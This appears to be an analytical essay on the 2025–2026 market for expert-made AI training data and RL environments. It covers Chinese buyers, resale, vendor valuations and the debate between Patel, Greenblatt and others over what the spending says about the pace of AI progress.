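Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. ChinaTalk and others have repeated this number, but it is a single estimate. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* traces it to two entrepreneurs who said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate covers data labelling in general, with no separate figure for RL environments.

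The known amounts add up to much less than $500 million. Chinese customers provided about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter, which is $40 million a year at June's run rate. AfterQuery, a smaller American vendor, gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers, about half its revenue. That leaves up to $410 million for Surge AI, Turing and other vendors, which is more than a quarter of Surge's and Turing's combined last reported sales. This is possible if those two have grown, but $500 million may be a little high.

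Vendors have started to attack each other over these sales. According to Inc. Russia, Ansari wrote on X that micro1, unlike some rivals, doesn't sell to Chinese developers, and that the results of such sales were visible in Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI. RB.RU's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (2026), which relays Forbes, reports that the founders of micro1 and Scale AI criticised Mercor in December. Foody confirmed that Mercor has Chinese customers but said they bring in less than 1% of revenue, and he denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. His figure doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier 2%, since Mercor's other sales have grown quickly.

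Mercor's critics here are its competitors, but Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, a free-market advocacy group, has called for targeted restrictions, according to Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026). Some evidence also suggests that this data can help Chinese models. Mercor says that training Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on 1,928 expert-prepared tasks raised the model's first-attempt success rate on a separate test from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor doesn't say that Alibaba bought those tasks, though ChinaTalk saw data indicating that Alibaba bought software-engineering environments from Mercor.

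Mercor seems to expect this business to grow. It plans to open an Asian office next year, partly to win Chinese developers as customers, according to two people cited in Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that Mercor has already hired a manager for the region.

Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* reports that the trade with China currently faces no serious legal barriers. If Washington banned it, vendors could lose up to half a billion dollars a year, and an observer could mistake the drop for a sign that AI could now generate its own training data.

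### One dataset, several buyers

Some of what Chinese developers buy is ready-made data that vendors have already sold to others. ChinaTalk points out that reselling the data costs vendors almost nothing, and that they want to do it soon because the data loses value as models improve.

Suppose a vendor pays experts $600,000 to write a set of pharmacy tasks and sells it to one developer for $900,000. The next year it makes nothing new, but sells the same set to three other developers for $300,000 each. Its revenue is $900,000 in both years, while its experts' pay falls from $600,000 to zero. Anyone who looked only at revenue would conclude that developers needed people as much as before.

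Resale therefore relieves a shortage without any automation, because several models learn from the same hour of expert work. One developer's spending is still a fair sign of what it wants. Each of the three later buyers presumably paid $300,000 because it couldn't make equally good tasks for less.

Mercor's margins give a rough idea of how common resale could be. Suppose its made-to-order work earns the 27% gross margin it had in 2025, and resold data earns 85%, the middle of the range for micro1's ready-made data. Resale would have to make up about 10% of revenue to lift the overall margin to 33%, as in the second quarter of 2026, and about a third to reach the 46% Mercor forecasts for 2027. Automation or higher prices could also explain the higher margins, so the 10% is probably too high, unless Mercor was already reselling a lot in 2025.

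Mercor's security breach is an extreme example of how cheap a copy of data can be. Hackers allegedly offered the stolen data for $1 million to buyers who didn't need exclusive use, according to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. At the time, Mercor was paying its experts more than that every day.

### Buying what rivals buy

According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers buy exactly the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know those products work, which saves them from wasting scarce computing power on testing bad environments. Surge AI encourages this practice by advertising environments made by "the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

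The evidence that American developers copy each other is weaker. They do care what rivals can learn from their orders, since some pay four to five times as much for exclusive material, and OpenAI and Google left Scale AI once Meta owned nearly half of it. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) estimates that each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on annotation. Rivalry could explain such similar budgets, but so could the companies' need for similar data to build similar products.

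Competition can raise spending on data even if data becomes no more useful. If one developer spends $2 million on spreadsheet tasks and wins customers, a second may spend $2 million on similar tasks to win them back. This doubles total spending without adding to what the best models can do. Competition also leads developers to buy more computing, so it gives little reason to expect data's share of the budget to rise.

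### Investors' money and small contracts

Kannegieter links demand for Mercor's data to fundraising by AI developers, which have more to spend on specialised data when they raise more money. This is plausible. Palazzolo reports that customers have also cut their spending on data from time to time, and also mentions that Scale AI missed its revenue and profit targets for a year.

Vendors have plenty of money too. In February 2026, Mercor offered micro1's employees signing bonuses of $500,000 to $2 million, according to Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026). But the largest vendors' growth seems to have come mostly from their customers' capital, not their investors'. *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI*, by Palazzolo and Weinberg, describes how Surge AI overtook Scale AI without money from investors. Sacra reports that Mercor made a $6 million profit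 in the first half of 2025 and was generating cash in early 2026, so it probably wasn't selling below cost to grow.

Developers also differ in how carefully they buy. The Information reports that at some developers, individual teams or even single researchers sign their own contracts with data start-ups. Anthropic has tried many start-ups, while OpenAI runs its purchases through a central data team. The smaller contracts range from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, so a start-up can reach $10 million in annualised revenue fairly quickly.

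Such contracts are often trials. If 20 teams each spend $500,000 on a new vendor, the vendor has $10 million in sales before anyone knows whether its tasks improve a model. This could explain why so many environment start-ups exist, but it only weakly explains the market as a whole. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI uses fewer vendors than Anthropic and still spends more on data.

Buyers of company records also show signs of haste. Businesses receive six-figure offers for their emails and documents, sometimes with 48 hours to decide, according to IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI*. Inc. Russia reports that micro1 pays between $100,000 and $2 million for a medium-sized company's data. At those prices, the $1 billion micro1 plans to spend would buy the records of 500 to 10,000 companies. If micro1 has misjudged what developers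 want, it will have spent a lot of money on data they don't need.

(The same coverage cites a forecast by Gartner, a research firm, that worldwide spending on AI data will rise from under $1 billion in 2025 to about $6.5 billion in 2027. Surge AI alone sold more than $1 billion in 2024, so Gartner must define the market narrowly, and its growth rate doesn't apply to vendors in general.)

### What valuations add

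Mercor's latest funding round valued it at $20 billion, and Forbes BiH puts Surge AI at $25 billion or more. These valuations reflect what investors expect the companies to earn in future, and are much larger than anything developers have paid for data. In Mercor's round, investors paid $750 million for a little under 4% of the company, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*.

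Mercor's valuation has in fact grown more slowly than its sales.

| | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $10B | $20B |
| Gross run rate | $0.45B | $3B |
| Valuation divided by run rate | 22 | 7 |
| Gross margin | 27% | 33% |
| Valuation divided by run rate after direct costs | 82 | 20 |

Investors now pay less than a third as much for each dollar of Mercor's sales as they did a year earlier. Some decline is normal as a company grows and has less room to expand. The decline might also reflect doubts about how long demand will last, but no public information shows how much each factor contributed. Either way, the doubled valuation doesn't show that investors have become more confident in human data.

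The Information warns against treating AI start-ups' revenue like that of older business software companies. A fairly clear reason in Mercor's case is that a developer that has received its 1,000 tax tasks may never order more, whereas software customers usually renew their subscriptions.

### Whether vendors can keep their customers

The same publication argues that data start-ups have no long-term defence against competition and that their boom may soon pass. Their customers can switch quickly, as Scale AI's did, and new vendors keep appearing. Mercor's offers of up to $2 million to a rival's staff also suggest that much of a vendor's value lies in employees who can leave.

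Mercor says its priorities are its network of experts, better matching and faster delivery. Contrary Research explains why these might protect it from competitors. Mercor had assessed 468,000 applicants by February 2025, partly through 20-minute video interviews run by AI. It can compare those assessments with how well people later do the work, which helps it choose better people for the next project. A new competitor could run similar interviews but wouldn't have years of results to compare them with.

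This advantage is probably real but modest. Experts can sign up with several vendors at once, and a developer with enough projects could build a similar record itself. Mercor's rising margin is some evidence for the advantage, since a company without one would normally have to cut prices as competitors multiplied.

Mercor also makes a separate claim, that "the bottleneck isn't compute, it's human expertise". Even if that were true, Mercor could still lose business, because developers could depend on experts for decades and hire them through another company. Mercor could also keep every customer while its experts did less and less of the work. Its success or failure is therefore poor evidence for either the persistent-scarcity or the transition reading.

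### How much of the growth these causes explain

Vendors' sales have grown from about $2.5 billion in 2024 to between $4.2 billion and $10 billion in 2026, an increase of $1.7–7.5 billion. The table gives a rough upper limit on how much new buyers and small contracts contributed to this increase. It is based on the assumptions that none of the demand in its rows existed in 2024, that other vendors make the same share of their sales to ordinary companies as Mercor does (9%), and that all sales by environment start-ups come from loosely supervised contracts.

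| Cause | Sales in 2026 | Share of growth, low market estimate | Share of growth, high market estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers | $0.5B | 29% | 7% |
| Customers that don't make foundation models | $0.4–0.9B | 22% | 12% |
| Small contracts with start-ups | $0.2–0.9B | 12% | 12% |
| **Total** | **$1.1–2.3B** | **63%** | **31%** |

The true shares are probably well below these totals, because some Chinese developers and ordinary companies were already customers in 2024. However, the second row could be too low if vendors such as Invisible depend more on ordinary companies than Mercor does. New American developers would add to the total, but no figures exist for them.

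The effects of rivalry and abundant capital are harder to estimate, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have bought with less money or weaker competitors. But they could account for all of the increase in its data spending. OpenAI's total research budget seems to have grown faster than its data costs in 2025, so data spending could have risen as much as it did without data becoming any scarcer relative to the other things OpenAI buys.

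Rivalry and capital can make developers buy more tasks, and buy them less carefully, but they don't explain why developers pay people to make those tasks. Developers would have little reason to buy human-made tasks if machine-made ones were as good.

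## What people infer from the spending about the pace of AI progress

Commentators draw opposite conclusions from the boom in spending on human data and training environments. Some think it shows that human-level AI is far away, because a system that learned the way people do would need far fewer purchased examples and practice tasks. Others expect the purchases to speed up AI progress, either by filling gaps in what models can do or by helping to automate AI research.

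### Dwarkesh Patel's dilemma

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel who wrote with Kourabi) has made the clearest argument for slower progress. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, reasons roughly like this:

1. AI developers pay for environments that teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel.
2. Either models will soon learn such skills on the job, as people do, or they won't.
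3. If they will, teaching the skills in advance is pointless.
4. If they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) isn't near.
5. Developers keep paying, which suggests that they expect models to go on learning poorly on the job.

Patel defines AGI as a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He expects it within a decade or two, so "isn't near" is a fairly modest claim. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the purchases to the era of expert systems, when companies paid specialists so that their reasoning could be written as code. Millidge says the need for so much expert effort has made him expect AGI only slightly later.

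The third premise is the weakest. Patel grants that it makes sense to train a model to use common tools fluently, because every copy then has the skill. Suppose a model could learn a spreadsheet program on the job for $5 of computing per customer. With a million customers, that would cost $5 million, so even a developer whose model was an excellent learner would rather pay $500,000 once for an environment. For a procedure that only one laboratory uses, learning on the job is cheaper.

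Patel thinks jobs depend heavily on local knowledge of that sort. He describes a dinner at which an AI researcher said a model could easily be trained to do one of a biologist's tasks, looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only resembles one. Patel replies that nobody would build a training pipeline for the way one lab prepares its slides, and then another for the lab's next small task. This is a good argument about what AI needs to do most jobs, but the spending adds little to it. Vendors mostly sell practice in skills that many customers share, and even a model that learns quickly might come with those skills already trained.

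### When a purchase pays for itself

A purchase can be worthwhile even if it soon becomes obsolete. In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $1 billion on environments, and the improved model earns it an extra $150 million of gross profit a month. The environments repay their cost in under seven months. If models that learn on the job make the environments useless after two years, the developer has still gained a net $2.6 billion.

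| Extra gross profit per month | Time to repay $1 billion | Gain or loss if obsolete after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| $150M | 6.7 months | +$2.6B |
| $50M | 20 months | +$0.2B |
| $20M | 50 months | −$0.5B |

If the benefit is worth $150 million a month, the purchase shows only that the developer expects it to last more than seven months. If it were worth $20 million a month, the purchase would show that the developer expects it to last more than four years, and Patel's inference would be much stronger. The higher figure isn't absurd for a large developer, since Anthropic's revenue averaged $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026.

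The calculation leaves out the cost of training on the environments. $1 billion buys a million tasks at $1,000 each. If each task uses the $2,400 of computing that Erdil and colleagues estimated, the total cost is $3.4 billion, and the developer needs almost 23 months to recover it. With $480 of computing per task, it needs about ten months. So the reply to Patel works best for tasks that are cheap to train on, and a developer that expected its purchases to be useless in two years would have to choose carefully among tasks that need a lot of computing.

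Patel's argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. Developers have to buy a great deal of practice material to teach current models skills that a new employee picks up quickly, and the purchases suggest that they don't expect this to change within months. That is a fair objection to the view that human-like learners have nearly arrived, but the spending doesn't show whether developers expect them in 2029 or 2040.

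Long-range plans would be better evidence of developers' expectations than their purchases are. When OpenAI forecast fast-growing data costs through 2030, it presumably didn't expect on-the-job learning to make such data pointless before then. But OpenAI isn't bound by its forecast, and an earlier one suggested the opposite.

### Practice in one skill, or in learning

In *We are near the end of the exponential*, Patel put the dilemma to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in February 2026. Amodei replied that Anthropic doesn't use environments to teach a model every skill. He compared training on them to early pre-training. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and began to handle tasks it had never seen. He said reinforcement learning is broadening in the same way, from mathematics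 competitions to code and then to many other tasks.

Amodei conceded that it is a "genuine puzzle" why models need so much more practice than people do. He guessed that this doesn't matter, because a trained model adapts well to whatever is in a long prompt. Patel wasn't satisfied and asked why companies still build environments to teach models to use Slack if an agent that learns as it works is already emerging, but Amodei would speak only for Anthropic.

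Surge AI's training run slightly supports Amodei's view, because practice in one fictional shop also improved the model's results on an outside test. But if broad practice produces general ability, developers should need to buy fewer tasks for each new field than for the last, and none has published figures showing this. In late 2025, Daniel Kang observed that developers were buying data for increasingly specific uses, which fits Patel's account better.

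One useful test of the disagreement, proposed by a reader who commented on Patel's essay, is whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster, with no further training. Patel infers from the purchases of environments that developers don't have a model that can learn this way. If training in more environments does make models faster learners, buying environments could be the way to produce one.

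Another reader thought OpenAI had hired people from Wall Street so that it could soon build products for high-paying customers, in which case the hiring would be weak evidence about its plans for AGI. This reader would have found Patel more convincing if OpenAI had bought data from a much wider range of industries. Vendors now advertise for doctors, lawyers, physicists and business managers, so the objection looks weaker, although the advertisements rarely name the developer.

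A forum reply to Millidge, *I think I agree with this?*, disputes the fourth premise. It says that developers identify a valuable skill, build training material for it and put that material into the next large training run. It argues that this process could automate most jobs within about a decade, even if no model ever learned as efficiently as a person. The commenter adds that models already generalise to some extent, that AI is automating the process, and that faster AI research could produce any new method still needed. The commenter is unsure which view is right, and asks what it would cost to give every major job the treatment that mathematics and coding now get.

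One coding project, KAT-Coder, produced more than 100,000 environments, which gives a rough idea of how many tasks an occupation might need. If each of 500 occupations needed 100,000 tasks at $1,000 each, the tasks would cost $50 billion. At OpenSWE's machine-made price of $163, they would cost about $8 billion. Training on them at $2,400 each would add $120 billion in either case. Spread over ten years, the more expensive version would cost $17 billion a year, less than OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026 alone. The price of tasks therefore wouldn't prevent the pipeline from working. The pipeline would fail if, as Patel thinks, no number of tasks were enough because so much of a job is particular to one workplace and changes from day to day.

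### Mechanize's case for expert knowledge

Mechanize, the start-up behind the $2,400 estimate, takes the persistent-scarcity reading further than most. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue that existing models have mastered what low-paid annotators could teach but struggle with long projects. They say experts' tacit knowledge, the know-how people can't fully put into words, is "now the bottleneck" to further progress.

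Their example is an infrastructure engineer, who keeps a company's computer systems running. A coding task with simple tests rewards a program that works in controlled conditions. A good engineer also plans for failures, attacks and sudden growth in use, and a model will learn to do so only if its environment contains those problems and its grader checks whether the program handles them. Besiroglu and colleagues think building such environments takes full-time specialists months, and that contractors who work on them for only a few hours can't do it.

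This is a plausible account of why a task might need an expert, but Mechanize sold environments, and the essay ends by advertising for engineers to build them. The essay also doesn't measure how much progress would slow without the experts. Mechanize is more cautious about where its methods lead in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, where it doubts that training models to reproduce existing software from precise specifications would give them people's open-ended abilities, and describes this training as a possible bridge to the next method.

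Mechanize's founders had a lot to gain from being right. The company was worth $500 million early in 2026, and by August Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, according to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026). Infobae also names Dwarkesh Patel as an investor, so he too has a financial interest in demand for environments. In September, IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) relayed a report that Google had completed its talent acquisition of Mechanize and Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind.

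The price of Google's deal with Mechanize is poor evidence of what developers think good expert data is worth, though Patel cited it as such in August. According to Infobae, Google wanted some of the staff and a non-exclusive licence to the technology. The $1.5 billion price works out to about $43 million for each of the company's 35 employees (Dina, 2026), and Google could have ordered environments from Mechanize for far less. It seems to have valued people who know which environments to build and how. That skill is scarce today, but it may or may not be hard for AI systems to learn.

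### Better environments and the trend

Some people thought developers had been using poor training environments and expected AI to improve faster once they bought good ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, disagreed in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He argued that developers had been acquiring better environments all along, so the progress of late 2024 and 2025 already included the effect.

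Greenblatt argues more generally that a steady trend is made up of many advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Without new advances like these, progress would slow. Money for environments also comes out of other work that was probably almost as valuable, so the net gain from moving it is small. He counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend, which gives roughly a 10% chance of another in any one year.

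This is a good reason not to predict either a sudden acceleration or a slowdown from rising data budgets, since developers were already spending more and more on data while AI improved at its recent pace. Progress would be at risk later if the trend depends on data budgets that keep multiplying and investors stop paying for them.

In September 2025, Greenblatt thought AI systems would struggle to build good training environments without much human help. He guessed that they would first need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours, which he expected in about three years. He also expected AI's contribution to building environments to grow gradually.

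By April 2026 AI had surpassed Greenblatt's expectations. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes AI agents completing software projects that would take people months, provided that the agents can easily check the results. Greenblatt wasn't sure that building environments was this kind of project, because the quality of an environment is hard to check. He also didn't know how much harm a fair number of badly flawed environments would do.

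In August he sounded more confident. He told Patel that AI systems are "actually pretty good" at making environments once they have some sense of what to make, and that developers use huge amounts of AI labour for it. His view had changed considerably in eleven months, which favours the transition reading, and he doesn't sell environments. But this is one person's judgement, and he may not know how much of the work humans do at the leading companies.

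### Would AI have improved with fewer experts?

In that August conversation, Patel's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt and Patel argued about expert data. Patel credits much of the progress since GPT-3.5 to an industry worth tens of billions of dollars that has collected expert judgement in environments and demonstrations. Vendors will probably sell less than that in 2026, about $4–10 billion, though Patel may be counting several years of sales, or work done inside the developers. Greenblatt doesn't think the last two doublings of expert data made a huge difference. He thinks environments improved mainly because developers learned what to build and had AI systems help build it.

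Greenblatt pointed out that developers spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data, which is close to the ratios that OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures suggest. Patel answered that the economy would stop without oil, even though oil is about 1.5% of the economy.

The production function from earlier shows how far apart they really are. Let $s$ be data's share of spending on data and computing, and $x$ the fraction of the data that remains after a cut. If the developer was dividing its money well before the cut, and keeps the same computing, its output changes to

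$$\frac{Y}{Y_0} = \left(1 - s + s\,x^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

(When σ = 1, this becomes $x^s$.) If developers spend ten dollars on computing for every dollar they spend on data, $s$ is 1/11. Undoing two doublings of the data leaves a quarter of it.

| σ | Output lost without the last two doublings | Output lost without any data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 100% |
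| 0.5 | 21% | 100% |
| 1 | 12% | 100% |
| 2 | 9% | 17% |

At σ = 0.5, losing the last two doublings of data slows progress moderately, while losing all the data stops it. Greenblatt and Patel could therefore both be right. Their disagreement matters most if σ is very low, because then even a partial shortage is severe. Nobody has measured σ for this kind of data.

Greenblatt suggested an experiment that would provide evidence on this question. One team would use today's methods and Anthropic's Mythos 5 model to build a post-training process from internet data and very little expert work. Another would use 2024 methods and a large number of experts. He expects the first team to do quite well, though he acknowledges that a model may struggle to produce something better than itself.

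Patel is already running a different experiment with a student, Jerry Han. They are combining training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2026 to see which contributed more. Greenblatt objected that pre-training data improved mostly because researchers got better at filtering the web. If the newer datasets turn out to have contributed more, that could therefore reflect better research and wouldn't show that paid experts were essential.

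### Human-made data in a feedback loop

Forecasts of very fast progress usually depend on AI systems doing AI research and building better systems, which then speed up the research further. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. In April, Greenblatt put the probability of full automation of AI research by that date at a little under 30%, up from around 15%. In August, he expected it in about 2030 or 2031. His median guess is that full automation would then produce four or five years' worth of progress in one year.

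On the persistent-scarcity reading, human-made data could limit this loop because experts don't work faster when AI research does. Suppose their output stays fixed while everything else that goes into progress grows, and data starts with the same share of 1/11. At σ = 0.5, multiplying the other inputs by ten makes progress 5.5 times as fast, and no increase, however large, can make it more than 11 times as fast. A fivefold speed-up is still possible, but the other inputs must grow 8.3-fold to produce it. At σ = 0.2, progress can never even double. (The other inputs include computing, which AI researchers can't multiply at will either, so the real limits could be tighter.)

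Hiring more people would help, and money might not be the obstacle. If a normal year of progress takes a million expert-made tasks at ten hours each, five years of progress in one year would take 50 million hours, or about $5.6 billion at Mercor's average pay of $111 an hour. That is nearly four times the hours Mercor's contractors seem to work now, but a large developer could afford it. Time would be a harder constraint, because experts write tasks around the failures of the newest model. If a better model appears every few weeks, a vendor that needs months to get a grader right will deliver tasks for a model that developers no longer train.

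The transition reading implies that this input grows along with the rest. If each new model halves the expert time needed per useful task, the same experts can supply twice as many tasks, and data becomes a shrinking cost. The opposite happened with the linguistics expert, who finished fewer useful tasks a week after GPT-5 replaced o3. Expert hours per useful task, measured from one model to the next, would be better evidence about the loop than any revenue figure.

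The loop may also be able to start with much less human data than the whole market supplies, since some of that data, such as lawyers' scoring guides, contributes little to training models to do AI research. Greenblatt thinks AI research suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a developer can set a model thousands of small problems, such as training a tiny language model to a given accuracy as fast as possible, and score the results automatically. Developers may have a cheap source of human examples too. The Information reported in September 2025 that some AI researchers were recording their meetings and decisions so that future models could learn to do their jobs.

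Patel argued in his essay that if developers believed they were about to automate AI research, they wouldn't need to teach models a consultant's skill with slides. But the payback calculation gives developers a reason to teach it anyway, since consultants' customers pay for those slides now. He also doubted that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give AI that ability, when people had failed to do so for decades. This second objection doesn't depend on the spending and is harder to dismiss.

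A loop that starts in AI research could still run short of data in other fields. Patel asks how the resulting system would know how to run a chip factory or persuade Congress to pass a bill, when coding models became good only with the help of coding environments. Greenblatt answers that developers would train it to learn quickly in many unfamiliar settings, and that it would then learn the factory's work at the factory. He says that in an hour a current model can understand a large codebase about as well as a person would after a few weeks, while models from around 2024 could understand it only about as well as a person would after a day. But the model's understanding then levels off well below that of a programmer who has worked on the code for two years. Patel says their disagreement seems to depend on how well this ability to learn transfers to new kinds of work, which he calls an empirical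 question.

Anthropic has made closing the loop part of its pitch to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, summarises the company's core business plan in those words, and reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop. It is less clear whether Anthropic is still buying environments on a large scale. The $1 billion budget that Epoch AI mentions was only under discussion, and Kourabi and Patel's account of Anthropic's many vendors dates from January 2026.

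Continued purchases wouldn't contradict a company's aim of replacing outside data with its own models, because it may need that data until the models can replace it. The length of the contracts is a little more suggestive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which will take years to spend, while environment contracts in the industry are often priced by the quarter. A company that expected to stop needing vendors would buy this way, but so might one that expected to need them indefinitely, since a vendor can deliver tasks within months and a data centre takes years to build.
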